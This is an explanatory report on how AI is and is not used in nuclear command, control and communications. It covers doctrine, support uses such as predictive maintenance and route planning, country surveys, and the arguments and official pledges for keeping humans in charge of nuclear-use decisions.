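# Why states have kept AI in nuclear command mostly to support work such as logistics, maintenance and route planning

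## How nuclear command and control works

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders direct their nuclear forces and prevent unauthorised use of them. Every state with nuclear weapons has some version of it. The American system is the easiest to study because the United States publishes a good deal of its doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, says the American system has about 250 separate component systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and cites a budget estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034.

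Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mostly in peripheral roles. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in ordering or carrying out a nuclear launch. The least disputed uses are support tasks such as logistics, maintenance and help with planning. Explaining this requires knowing what each part of NC3 does, and which parts could start a nuclear war or prevent a legitimate response to one.

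### The five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The Department of Defense lists these functions in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 13-550* cites a secret Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction as their origin, but the definitions have become public, and Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, sets them out.

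Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and logistic support of nuclear forces and weapons. For example, it includes replacing a worn pump in a missile silo and shipping the new pump from a depot.

Planning means developing and modifying plans for using nuclear weapons. A staff officer might work out which bomber could reach a given target, how long the flight would take and which countries it would cross. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) adds that planning also covers other forces, and that it keeps American forces able to survive an attack and respond quickly.

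Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about friendly and hostile forces, possible targets and events around the world. An analyst who notices that another country's submarines have left port is doing this work. Its most urgent part is early warning, in which satellites, radars and the staff who interpret their data detect and assess a possible missile attack.

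In nuclear doctrine, decision-making includes the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons. For example, a general might tell the president on a conference call what the radars show and what the options are. Decision support refers to tools that summarise the information or prepare the options for such a call, while the leader still makes the decision.

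Force direction means carrying out the decision. It includes sending a submarine crew the coded order to fire or an order to stop.

The list describes kinds of work, and it would be a mistake to picture five separate machines. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to blur in a crisis, as leaders and operators work against the clock with conflicting reports. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe how warning data flow continuously into decision support, and how both then feed the choice of targets. They also point out that many of the same systems serve conventional forces. (Strictly, doctrine assigns the five functions to "nuclear command and control", meaning the exercise of authority, and keeps "NC3" for the means of exercising it. Most writers run the two together.)

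### Always and never

One rule shapes the design of all this equipment. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Cortino and Murphy apply the same rule to NC3: a presidential order must get through whatever the conditions, and no launch may happen by accident or without the president's authority.

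Saltini and colleagues distinguish positive controls, which ensure that a legitimate order to use nuclear weapons is carried out, from negative controls, which prevent any other use. Positive controls include bombers on alert and radios hardened against the effects of a nuclear explosion. Negative controls include electronic locks that need a code, the requirement that two people act together, and the storage of warheads apart from their missiles.

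The two halves of this requirement conflict. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that forces that can fire at a moment's notice are more likely to fire inadvertently, while forces with many safeguards are easier for an enemy to destroy or disable. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. According to *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan thought it required American military commands to do the impossible.

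Designers therefore have good reason to be wary of any change, even one that looks like an improvement. If engineers lower the threshold at which a warning system raises an alert, for example, the system will miss fewer real attacks but produce more false alarms, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect. A better filter might reduce both kinds of error on average but introduce a new fault that nobody thought to look for. Engineers also cannot switch the system off while they work on it. The Department of Defense requires the "thin line", the set of survivable links joining the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders, to keep working throughout any modernisation. A replacement has to satisfy both halves of the rule from its first day in service.

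### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose that an adversary launches missiles at the United States. Infrared satellites detect the launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars later follow the missiles along their course. The Department of Defense describes four steps:

1. Surveillance: sensors around the world detect, identify and report the event.
2. Correlation: staff and computers combine the sensor reports with intelligence.
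3. Warning: operators read automated displays and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether the information is valid.
4. Assessment: the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

The process draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. A reflection or fault that causes a false reading from an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one from a radar at the same moment.

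The president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then receive the assessment in an emergency conference. A companion Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority describes the next steps. Military leaders explain the options. The president can choose from a set of prepared war plans, reportedly in a satchel that a military aide carries close by, or, if time permits, ask US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs nuclear operations, to prepare an alternative. To give an order, the president proves his identity with codes unique to him and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Coded messages then go out to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

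Missiles launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from a submarine closer to the coast in perhaps half that. To fire back before the warheads land, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch in that time. Mechanical and administrative steps take up part of it, leaving the president, by some analysts' estimates, under 10 minutes to take in the warning, weigh the options and decide. The president would have even less time if the missiles came from a submarine.

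Launch under attack, which some writers call launch on warning, means firing after a warning of incoming missiles but before they hit. Blair (2020) lists it in *Loose Cannons* among the wartime contingencies for which American forces have programmed plans, along with a counterattack after absorbing an enemy strike. The ten-minute estimate applies only to launch under attack. A president can also wait and retaliate later, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might well survive an attack. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in a conflict that escalates slowly.

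Analysts disagree about whether the prompt option should exist. Critics point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War and argue that a president who had responded to one within the half hour would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders answer that a president can always choose to wait, that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders may be right about how a sensible president would behave, but the option remains in the plans, so a tool that supplies warning or advice has to be good enough for a president with ten minutes to decide as well as for one with more time.

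### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. He may take advice, but he does not need the agreement of his military leaders or of Congress, and the Congressional Research Service says that neither can overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs helps to authenticate the order and to make sure that the president understands its implications, but is not in the chain of command for a launch. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, which leaves some room for objection, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* lists sole authority among the measures meant to stop rogue commanders, or mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, from causing a launch. Sole authority does not protect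 against a bad decision by the president, so a lot depends on what he hears in the few minutes he has to decide.

Any nuclear-armed state needs the kinds of step in the American sequence, but who takes them and how fast can differ. According to Saltini and colleagues, India has a Nuclear Command Authority with two tiers, a Political Council under the prime minister and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also a collective body under the prime minister, and a military organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters for it. Both countries keep their command centres close to the seat of government and have less infrastructure than the United States or Russia, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable much of it. China's system is simpler than the American or Russian one and has less old hardware to work around.

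### Three kinds of software

People use "AI" for several technologies that behave differently. Rule-based automation follows rules that people wrote, such as raising an alert when a heat signature exceeds a set level. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and an engineer can read the rules to find out why. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile early warning relies on this type of software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result.

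In machine learning, engineers give a program past data, such as sensor readings from engines that later failed and engines that did not, and the program adjusts its internal values until its predictions fit those data. The program can find patterns too intricate for a person to write as a rule. In larger systems, which pass data through many layers of calculation, it is also hard for people to read the rule the program has arrived at. Its accuracy on a new case depends heavily on how closely that case resembles the past data.

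Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. One could condense a stack of intelligence reports into a page or draft a list of options. Its answer may change if the same request is worded slightly differently.

Because Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs as AI, they can write that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. That statement would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean language models. Mishra and Reiner also observe that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This preference follows from the always/never rule and favours written rules over learned patterns.

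### Human in the loop, and the line between support and critical work

A human is in the loop when a system cannot complete a given action until a person approves it, so the safeguard depends on which actions need approval. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on beginning or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that precede a launch order. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires positive human action. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, gave a similar assurance and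 planned to use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. The assurance and the plan are compatible because a person who approves an action based on machine-prepared material is still in the loop, even if they could not have produced the material or did not have time to check it.

Doctrine describes all five functions as critical. A narrower meaning is more useful for questions about AI, and the 2022 wording comes close to it. In this narrower sense, a function is critical if its failure could cause, prevent or distort a decision to use nuclear weapons. The critical functions are early warning, decision support, authorisation and the transmission of orders. Support functions keep nuclear forces ready but do not involve warning of an attack, advising on a strike or transmitting an order.

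Logistics and maintenance fall within force management and count as support work here. Route planning belongs to the planning function and is harder to classify, because the calculations may be much the same for support work and for a strike. Only routine route planning, such as working out a supply flight between two bases, counts as support here. Working out a bomber's path to its target is part of preparing a strike, and the Department of Defense lists overflight and flight times among the factors planners weigh when they match forces to targets.

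AI could in principle serve any of the five functions. Drawing on STRATCOM's stated priorities and other official documents, Saltini and colleagues expect its main roles to be in warning and decision support, where saving a few minutes would matter most. Yet it appears first in supply, repair and routine planning.

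## What AI does in nuclear forces today, and why support work came first

Nuclear-armed states appear to have been restrained about AI in that none lets it decide on a launch, and nothing in the public record clearly contradicts this. But if AI includes rule-based automation, it has done part of the work of warning, strike planning and handling orders since the 1950s.

Most public knowledge of the subject comes from a handful of surveys of open sources. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on official documents, technical papers, press reports and company announcements from the three countries. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), written for the US State Department, rates how likely it was that the United States,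 Russia and China were using or developing AI for each part of their nuclear operations in 2022. Both rely heavily on inference. Saalman often writes that AI has the "potential" to improve a system, or that experts think it is present, and some of the entries are computerised equipment with no evident AI.

### Bombers, missiles and warheads

The best-known American example is the B-52H, a bomber that dates from the early 1960s and still has a nuclear role. Saalman finds indications that AI supports its maintenance, intelligence-gathering, decision-making and communications. Maintenance crews use drones from Skydio and Near Earth Autonomy to collect data about the aircraft's surface, which makes the work safer and more efficient. Saalman also lists data analysis for mission planning and resource allocation, but does not say what the software calculates or whether it learns from data. The list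 also includes a portable communications unit that combines a 5G network, cloud computing and a satellite link, and is hardened against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The unit could carry data for an AI program but is not itself AI. Saalman infers similar uses for the B-2 bomber because the two aircraft need similar capabilities.

The office that manages the F-35 fighter has chosen software from the company C3 AI to predict problems and keep more aircraft ready to fly. Only one version of the F-35 can carry nuclear bombs, so this is a nuclear use in a loose sense. Much of the maintenance AI in nuclear forces probably comes from tools that an air force buys for all its aircraft.

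Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II submarine-launched missile. The land-based Minuteman III has a sophisticated inertial navigation system, which calculates the missile's position from its measured movements, but the system does not learn or adapt.

Official documents give more detail about AI in warhead work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the warheads, released an AI strategy in March 2024. It covers designing and producing parts, speeding up simulation, testing and certifying what the factories make, maintaining the stockpile, and inspecting warheads for signs of ageing. The Energy Department also says it already uses AI in modelling and simulation.

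Machine learning can help with simulation. A detailed physics simulation of one component can take a supercomputer days. Engineers can run it for a few hundred designs, train a program on the results, and use that program to estimate within seconds how thousands of other designs would behave. They run the full simulation again only on the designs that look best. If the quick estimate was wrong about one of those, they lose some computing time.

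The weapons laboratories are also adopting language models. According to Saalman, OpenAI said in January 2025 that up to 15,000 researchers in the national laboratories would work with its newest models, and that it would work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The nuclear part of the partnership was supposed to focus on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. The announcement shows that the scientists have access to the models but gives little information about how they use them.

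### Protecting the networks

Nuclear command depends on computer networks that an enemy could try to enter or disable. Monitoring software based on machine learning establishes what activity is normal and flags departures from it, such as a user logging in at an odd hour or a computer sending data to an unfamiliar address. McDonnell and colleagues expect such tools to find weaknesses faster than people can, help with software patches, and sort incidents by urgency.

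They judged it very likely that the United States was exploring machine learning to monitor and protect its NC3 networks. They based this on a news report of a general's comments on AI in network defence and on a Navy programme for assessing the security of its own commands' networks. This evidence concerns military networks in general, and they inferred, reasonably, that it extends to nuclear ones.

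Whether this is support work depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it only alerts a technician, a false alarm wastes some of the technician's time, as it would in maintenance. If it can disconnect a suspect computer from the network without human approval, a false alarm during a crisis might break a link that a presidential order needs. The software would then be performing a critical function under the definition used so far, even though its purpose is upkeep.

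### Warning, orders and strike planning

The United States began using automation to warn of attack decades before it began inspecting the B-52 with drones. In the late 1950s it built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that combined data from hundreds of radars to track Soviet bombers and direct fighters and missiles towards them. Until then, people pieced together the air picture and matched each interceptor to a target by hand. McDonnell and colleagues count the system as AI by the standards of its day.

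They were certain that the United States still used rule-based software to combine sensor data for warning, because one of them had visited an early-warning radar on Cape Cod in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) also describes the American software as rule-based. It reports on a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies, who broadly understood that AI was already part of nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing (extracting useful information from raw sensor data). According to the report, the United States is probably exploring machine learning, but whether it is considering language models and other generative AI is unclear.

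The table shows how McDonnell and colleagues rated the functions closest to a launch decision. They used the vocabulary of US intelligence agencies, in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certainly" 95 to 99 per cent.

| Function | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Rule-based combination of sensor data definitely in use | Modelling of the military and political situation almost certainly in use; AI for warning radars very likely in development | Roughly even chance that development is under way |
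| Decision support | Unclear whether work for conventional forces extends to nuclear decisions | Almost certainly in use at the national defence centre | Very likely under study |
| Transmission of orders | Rule-based automation in use | Automation almost certainly in use | Rule-based automation almost certainly in use for land-based missiles |
| Strike planning | Route planning for stealth aircraft and cruise missiles likely in development | Modelling almost certainly in use | Unclear |

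Some of these ratings rest on little evidence. The one for American route planning cites a 1993 study by the research organisation RAND, which shows that planners had long worked on the problem but is too old to show what software they use now. For Chinese early warning, McDonnell and colleagues found no credible Chinese source that described such work. They inferred their rating from China's general enthusiasm for military AI and from Chinese admissions that the country's warning systems were weak.

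The ratings also leave out maintenance and logistics, because McDonnell and colleagues defined nuclear operations as eight functions, from targeting to assessing damage after a strike. Their study is therefore good evidence that automation exists in critical work, but it does not show how much AI the same countries were using in support work by 2022.

### The record outside the United States

Russia has automated some of the steps between a launch order and a launch. McDonnell and colleagues, citing an earlier book on nuclear command, describe a system called Signal-A in which the equipment at each launcher stores several flight plans. The launch order needs only the number of a plan, and the equipment selects the matching flight path within 10 to 15 seconds. The equipment is only looking up a plan in a stored list, and a person still has to send the order. Perimetr, a "dead hand" system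 meant to ensure retaliation after an attack has killed or cut off the country's leaders, is harder to assess. Russian military writers insist on keeping humans in the loop, but Perimetr reportedly allows some automated operations, and outsiders do not know exactly which.

China publishes much less about its nuclear command than the United States does, and most of Saalman's entries on China concern military AI that could serve nuclear forces. In November 2020 a branch of the Chinese military reportedly ordered an AI platform for detecting cyber threats. Researchers at the air force's early-warning academy have reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight and are hard to track. The military uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, has published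 AI research on materials and on simulating debris clouds. Saalman writes that the H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have" some AI, and finds no mention of China's submarine-launched missiles in the country's discussions of AI.

The clearest evidence from India concerns missile production. In February 2025, the director of a defence laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including versions of the Agni and Prithvi that can carry nuclear warheads. Saalman also reports that the Indian Navy is thought to be adding AI to the system that monitors propulsion, electrical power and damage on its next generation of warships, including nuclear vessels. Indian officials avoid discussing AI's role in nuclear forces. A 2022 government report on military AI covers logistics, supply chains and maintenance without using the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused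 to talk to Saalman about the subject.

Britain and France have both made AI central to their defence strategies, but that doesn't show whether or how their nuclear forces use it. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, studied the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed and found limited public information on AI in the nuclear systems of any except the United States. Her organisation, the European Leadership Network, commissioned reviews of the literature from Britain, China, France and Russia to help fill the gap. The reviews could describe each country's debate about AI, but that debate is weak evidence of what its forces have installed.

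None of these studies surveys Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so they support no conclusions about those countries. General statements about what "states" do with AI in nuclear forces rest mostly on American evidence, with some from China, India and Russia.

### How predictive maintenance works

Mechanics have traditionally replaced a part when it breaks or after a fixed number of hours. Waiting for a breakdown can ground an aircraft when it is needed, while replacing parts on a fixed schedule wastes some that still have life left and misses others that wear out early. Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair data to estimate which parts will fail soon, so mechanics can inspect or replace those first.

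Engineers can train a machine learning program to predict when the hydraulic pumps on a fleet of transport aircraft will fail. Sensors record each pump's pressure, temperature and vibration on every flight, and repair logs show when pumps failed and what the mechanics found inside. The engineers divide this history into short periods and label each one by whether the pump failed within, for example, the next 50 flying hours. They train the program to give high scores to readings that came shortly before a failure and low scores to the rest. They then test it on pumps left out of the training data, because it may have memorised quirks of the pumps it was trained on.

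Next, the engineers choose a threshold, and every pump that scores above it goes for inspection. As in a warning system, a lower threshold means fewer missed faults but more false alarms. A mechanic opens each flagged pump and records its condition, and the engineers add the result to the data for the next round of training.

This feedback has gaps. Once a mechanic has replaced a flagged pump, engineers cannot find out whether it would have failed, so they have to go by visible wear instead. A pump with a low score gets no extra inspection, so a fault in it will show up only at the next scheduled check or when it breaks. It therefore makes sense to keep some scheduled checks and to inspect a few unflagged pumps at random.

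Suppose that 50 of 1,000 parts are faulty. The model flags 45 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 sound parts, or about 48.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Roughly half of the 93 alarms are false, and each false alarm leads to one unnecessary inspection. Mechanics using the model therefore inspect about two parts for every fault they find. Without it, they would have to inspect all 1,000 parts to find the 50 faults, or 20 parts for every fault. Even with the model, they need the scheduled checks to find the five faulty parts it missed.

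The model classifies 947 of the 1,000 parts correctly, or roughly 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly and would be useless. When faults are rare, overall accuracy is a poor guide, and a buyer should ask how many faults the model finds and how many of its alarms are false.

The share of alarms that are false also grows as faults become rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 parts were faulty, a model with the same error rates would find four or five of them and still flag about 50 sound parts, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A maintenance unit could tolerate that if inspections were quick, but a false alarm of nuclear attack could do far more harm than an unnecessary inspection.

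### How a route planner works

Planning a supply route requires no machine learning. The software treats the map as a network of places joined by legs and gives each leg a number, which might measure hours, fuel or money. In 1959, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method for finding the route with the lowest total.

Suppose that a depot has to send a spare engine to a bomber base, and that transport aircraft can stop at two airfields, A and B. The depot is 2 hours from A and 5 hours from B. A is 2 hours from B and 7 hours from the base, and B is 3 hours from the base. The program works outwards from the depot:

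1. It records 2 hours for A and 5 hours for B. The time for A is final, because the only other way to reach A begins with the 5-hour leg to B.
2. From A it can reach B in 2 + 2 = 4 hours, which beats 5, so it replaces the old figure. It can also reach the base in 2 + 7 = 9 hours.
3. B is now the nearest place without a final time, so 4 hours becomes final for B. From there it can reach the base in 4 + 3 = 7 hours, which beats 9.
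4. Only the base remains, and its time of 7 hours is final. The cheapest route goes from the depot through A and B to the base.

On a network with thousands of legs, the program repeats the same step, each time continuing from the nearest place without a final time, so it doesn't have to list every possible route. As long as no leg has a negative cost, the method always finds the lowest-cost path for the costs the planner entered. If a storm closes an airfield, the planner deletes its legs and runs the program again. Scheduling a whole fleet with limited cargo space and fixed delivery times is much harder, and software for it often finds a good plan that may not be the best. Machine learning can help estimate the costs, for example by predicting delays at a busy airfield from past traffic.

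A dispatcher can check the proposed route by adding three numbers and confirming that both airfields are open. Confirming that no quicker route exists takes more work, but missing one does little harm. Suppose the database is out of date and the leg from B to the base actually takes 6 hours. The engine then arrives after 10 hours, while a direct flight from A to the base would have delivered it in 9.

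The same calculation can plan a bomber's path to its target if the planner weights each leg by the danger from enemy radars and missiles. An out-of-date danger figure could then get the crew killed and make the mission fail. The figures are also harder to correct, because nobody can fly the route in peacetime to check them. McDonnell and colleagues similarly worry that a missile guidance program trained on an enemy's peacetime defences, and on guesses about its wartime ones, may fail when the enemy does something new.

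### What makes a use acceptable

In both pump inspections and supply flights, errors do little harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, and a poor route wastes an hour. People can check the software's output against something they can observe, and they have time to do so before anything irreversible happens. Pumps wear out and aircraft arrive late often enough that engineers soon learn whether the software is getting worse.

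Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop reasoned similarly. One presenter described logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk areas that should pose little if any danger to stability or to control of nuclear weapons. Presenters were also less concerned about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that are meant to support a rapid decision and that nobody can check. The workshop concluded that AI is most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exist and people can supervise. Participants considered war planning, targeting and decision support higher-risk.

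This is the opinion of 30 well-informed people, and the report contains no measurements to support it. The participants knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to extend AI in nuclear command. The four conditions explain why specialists worry little about maintenance software, but there is no evidence that any government formally applies them before buying a system.

Some uses meet only part of the list. Stockpile work allows time for checking, and engineers can compare a model's output with inspections and laboratory tests. But the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so nobody can check a prediction about a complete warhead by detonating one. The feedback is much poorer than for pumps. Because a mistaken belief that a type of warhead is sound could persist for years, stockpile upkeep needs more caution than the label "support work"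 suggests.

Early warning belongs with the high-risk uses under the conditions the workshop proposed, although the workshop report lists it among the low-stakes ones. The report refers to rule-based software that merges several streams of data, and operators have long experience with such programs. That familiarity may well make them less risky than new software, but the stakes depend on what people do with the output, and a president may have under ten minutes to act on a warning.

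Using AI for maintenance may also carry some risk. McDonnell and colleagues expect predictive maintenance to make weapons less likely to fail when leaders order their use. But it would also keep more weapons available at any one time, and they are unsure how that would affect a leader's decision to escalate. If one side's forces became noticeably readier than the other's, both sides might behave differently in a crisis. This effect is probably small compared with that of a faulty warning, and any improvement in maintenance could have it, with or without AI.

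### How much of the claim holds

No public source shows a state that lets AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This finding covers only what outsiders know, because much of the subject is secret and Perimetr remains partly unexplained. The finding is stronger for the United States than for any other country.

AI does more than support work in nuclear forces. Rule-based software already combines warning data and transmits orders in the United States, and very probably automates parts of command in Russia and China too. Planners have used automation as well. Support work came first only if AI means machine learning, and even then the evidence is mainly American and consists largely of announcements. The record does show that specialists object least to machine learning in maintenance and logistics, and that its use in warning and advice is still mostly being explored or planned, including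 in American plans for decision aids.

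## The view that only humans may decide on nuclear use

Specialists tolerate AI in maintenance and logistics partly because mistakes there do little harm. Many diplomats and officials also hold that a machine should never decide on nuclear use, however few mistakes it makes. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, telling the Security Council that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". If governments limit AI because of this belief, better software will not change that. How much the belief explains these limits depends on the reasons behind it and on which parts of nuclear command governments have promised to keep under human control.

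### Responsibility, law and the chance to reconsider

The moral reason for requiring a human decision is responsibility. A nuclear strike on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and whoever orders one should have to give reasons for it and face blame, removal or trial if the reasons were bad. A program cannot be held responsible in this way. If one launched missiles on its own, nobody would have decided to kill the people who died. Its programmers could say that they had only written general rules, the officers that they had only kept the equipment running, and the president that nobody had consulted him.

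Egypt's representative made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. He wanted to preserve human responsibility for any use of lethal force, whatever the type of weapon. The committee also heard that an algorithm might work out what is legal but could never determine what is ethical.

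The legal reason for this view is that the laws of war bind people. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A court can try a commander who ignores these duties. American officers have to obey only legal orders, but if the launch were automatic, they would have no order to question. Automation may reduce accountability less than it seems to, however, because a court could convict the leader who switched the system on, much as it could convict someone who set a lethal trap.

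The strategic reason is that a leader should be able to reconsider before launching, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A president who receives a warning can wait for a second report or telephone the other side's leader. He may conclude that the attack is small or unauthorised and that answering with hundreds of warheads would achieve nothing. Under an automatic system, the last chance to reconsider comes when somebody switches it on, which could be months earlier, before anyone knows what the crisis is about.

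### What a perfect machine would change

People who give these reasons usually also fear that a machine would make mistakes, but the strategic reason would still apply to a machine that never mistook a harmless rocket for an attack and always followed its instructions exactly. The machine would still need a rule, such as to fire at a given list of targets once 50 warheads are on their way. Sensors cannot detect whether retaliation is right, so a person would have to write the rule. That person would be making the nuclear decision in advance, without knowing the circumstances.

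However, giving a leader the chance to reconsider may weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expects hesitation may be more willing to attack. Dead-hand systems address that worry by making retaliation harder to withhold. A government that gives up the chance to reconsider in order to strengthen deterrence may be making a terrible strategic judgment, but it is not violating a principle.

Suppose the machine could also predict, without error, what the president would decide after a full day's thought, and then carried out that decision. The strategic reason would lose most of its force, because the machine would hold back whenever he would have. The legal reason would last only while the law required a human order, which a legislature could change. The moral reason would remain, because nobody would have chosen to kill the people in the target cities or had the chance to refuse.

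A critic can answer that the victims gain nothing from a person having chosen their deaths. This objection is stronger if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose leaders would wrongly fire after 2 in every 1,000 false warnings, and a machine after 1. Insisting on a human decision would then double the risk of a mistaken launch for the sake of accountability, and few people would accept that if they were sure of the numbers. Defenders can reply that nobody could be sure, since measuring either rate would take thousands of real crises. This is a good reply in practice, but it relies on doubt about the machine. Without that doubt, the moral reason for requiring a human decision will persuade mainly people who think responsibility matters apart from its consequences.

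The moral objection to letting a machine choose mass killing is also no reason to keep software out of maintenance work, such as dealing with worn pumps. It does not rule out software that sorts radar data either, provided that the president still makes a real choice.

### What governments have promised

The first official American commitment to restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had recommended such restrictions in 2021. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a government statement along the same lines. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview with two former officials, he recalls that Defence Department staff found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would use AI that way. McGuire thinks the sentence got into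 the review partly because they had larger matters to argue about. His account suggests that the commitment was easy to make, since it ruled out something that nobody at the Pentagon was planning.

Britain and France adopted their own versions later in 2022. Commitments since then vary in what they cover and how formal they are.

| Commitment | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review |
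| Britain and France, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Statement of long-standing policy |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching sentences in the two governments' accounts of a meeting |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The carrying out of a president's decision, which should require positive human action | Declaration in law that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards |
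| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement to a UN committee |

None of these commitments covers Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

It took the United States a couple of years to obtain the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Pranay Vaddi, the other guest on ChinaTalk, who directed arms control policy at the US National Security Council, would not call it an agreement. He still considers it a success because American and Chinese officials seldom include the same sentence in both accounts of a meeting.

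India's statement is as narrow as the Chinese-American one. Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the UN's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. News India Times (2026) adds that India wants a "human-in-the-loop" for any such decision, but it quotes no sentence in which Tewari asks for one.

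### "Informing and executing" against "the decision to use"

Some uses of AI would satisfy one wording and break the other. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and displays a warning that an attack is under way on the president's screen before any officer has reviewed it. The president then decides what to do. This satisfies the Chinese-American sentence, because a human made the decision, but it breaks the American promise of 2022, because nobody approved a step critical to informing him.

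If the president chose a war plan and a program then sent the launch commands with no crew involved, a human would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but the program would have carried out the decision. That would be contrary to both the promise in the 2022 posture review and the principle in the defence act. The act is narrower than the review because its principle concerns carrying out a decision and does not mention informing one.

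None of these commitments covers a program that predicts which missile guidance units will fail, or one that plans a supply flight. The pledges are consistent with states using AI mostly for support, but they do not limit it to that role. Even the 2022 wording does not bar AI from early warning or decision support, and it leaves officials to judge which steps are critical. McGuire says that people sometimes mistake the principle for a ban on AI throughout NC3, a reading he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection.

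Both former officials also read the principle as applying mainly to the first use of nuclear weapons in a war. McGuire is clear that a human must make that decision, because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Once nuclear weapons are in use, he thinks AI will probably make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear strikes. Vaddi imagines a president approving one overall option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their targets without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works like this now, and he is thinking about 30 years ahead. McGuire would be comfortable with a clear line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

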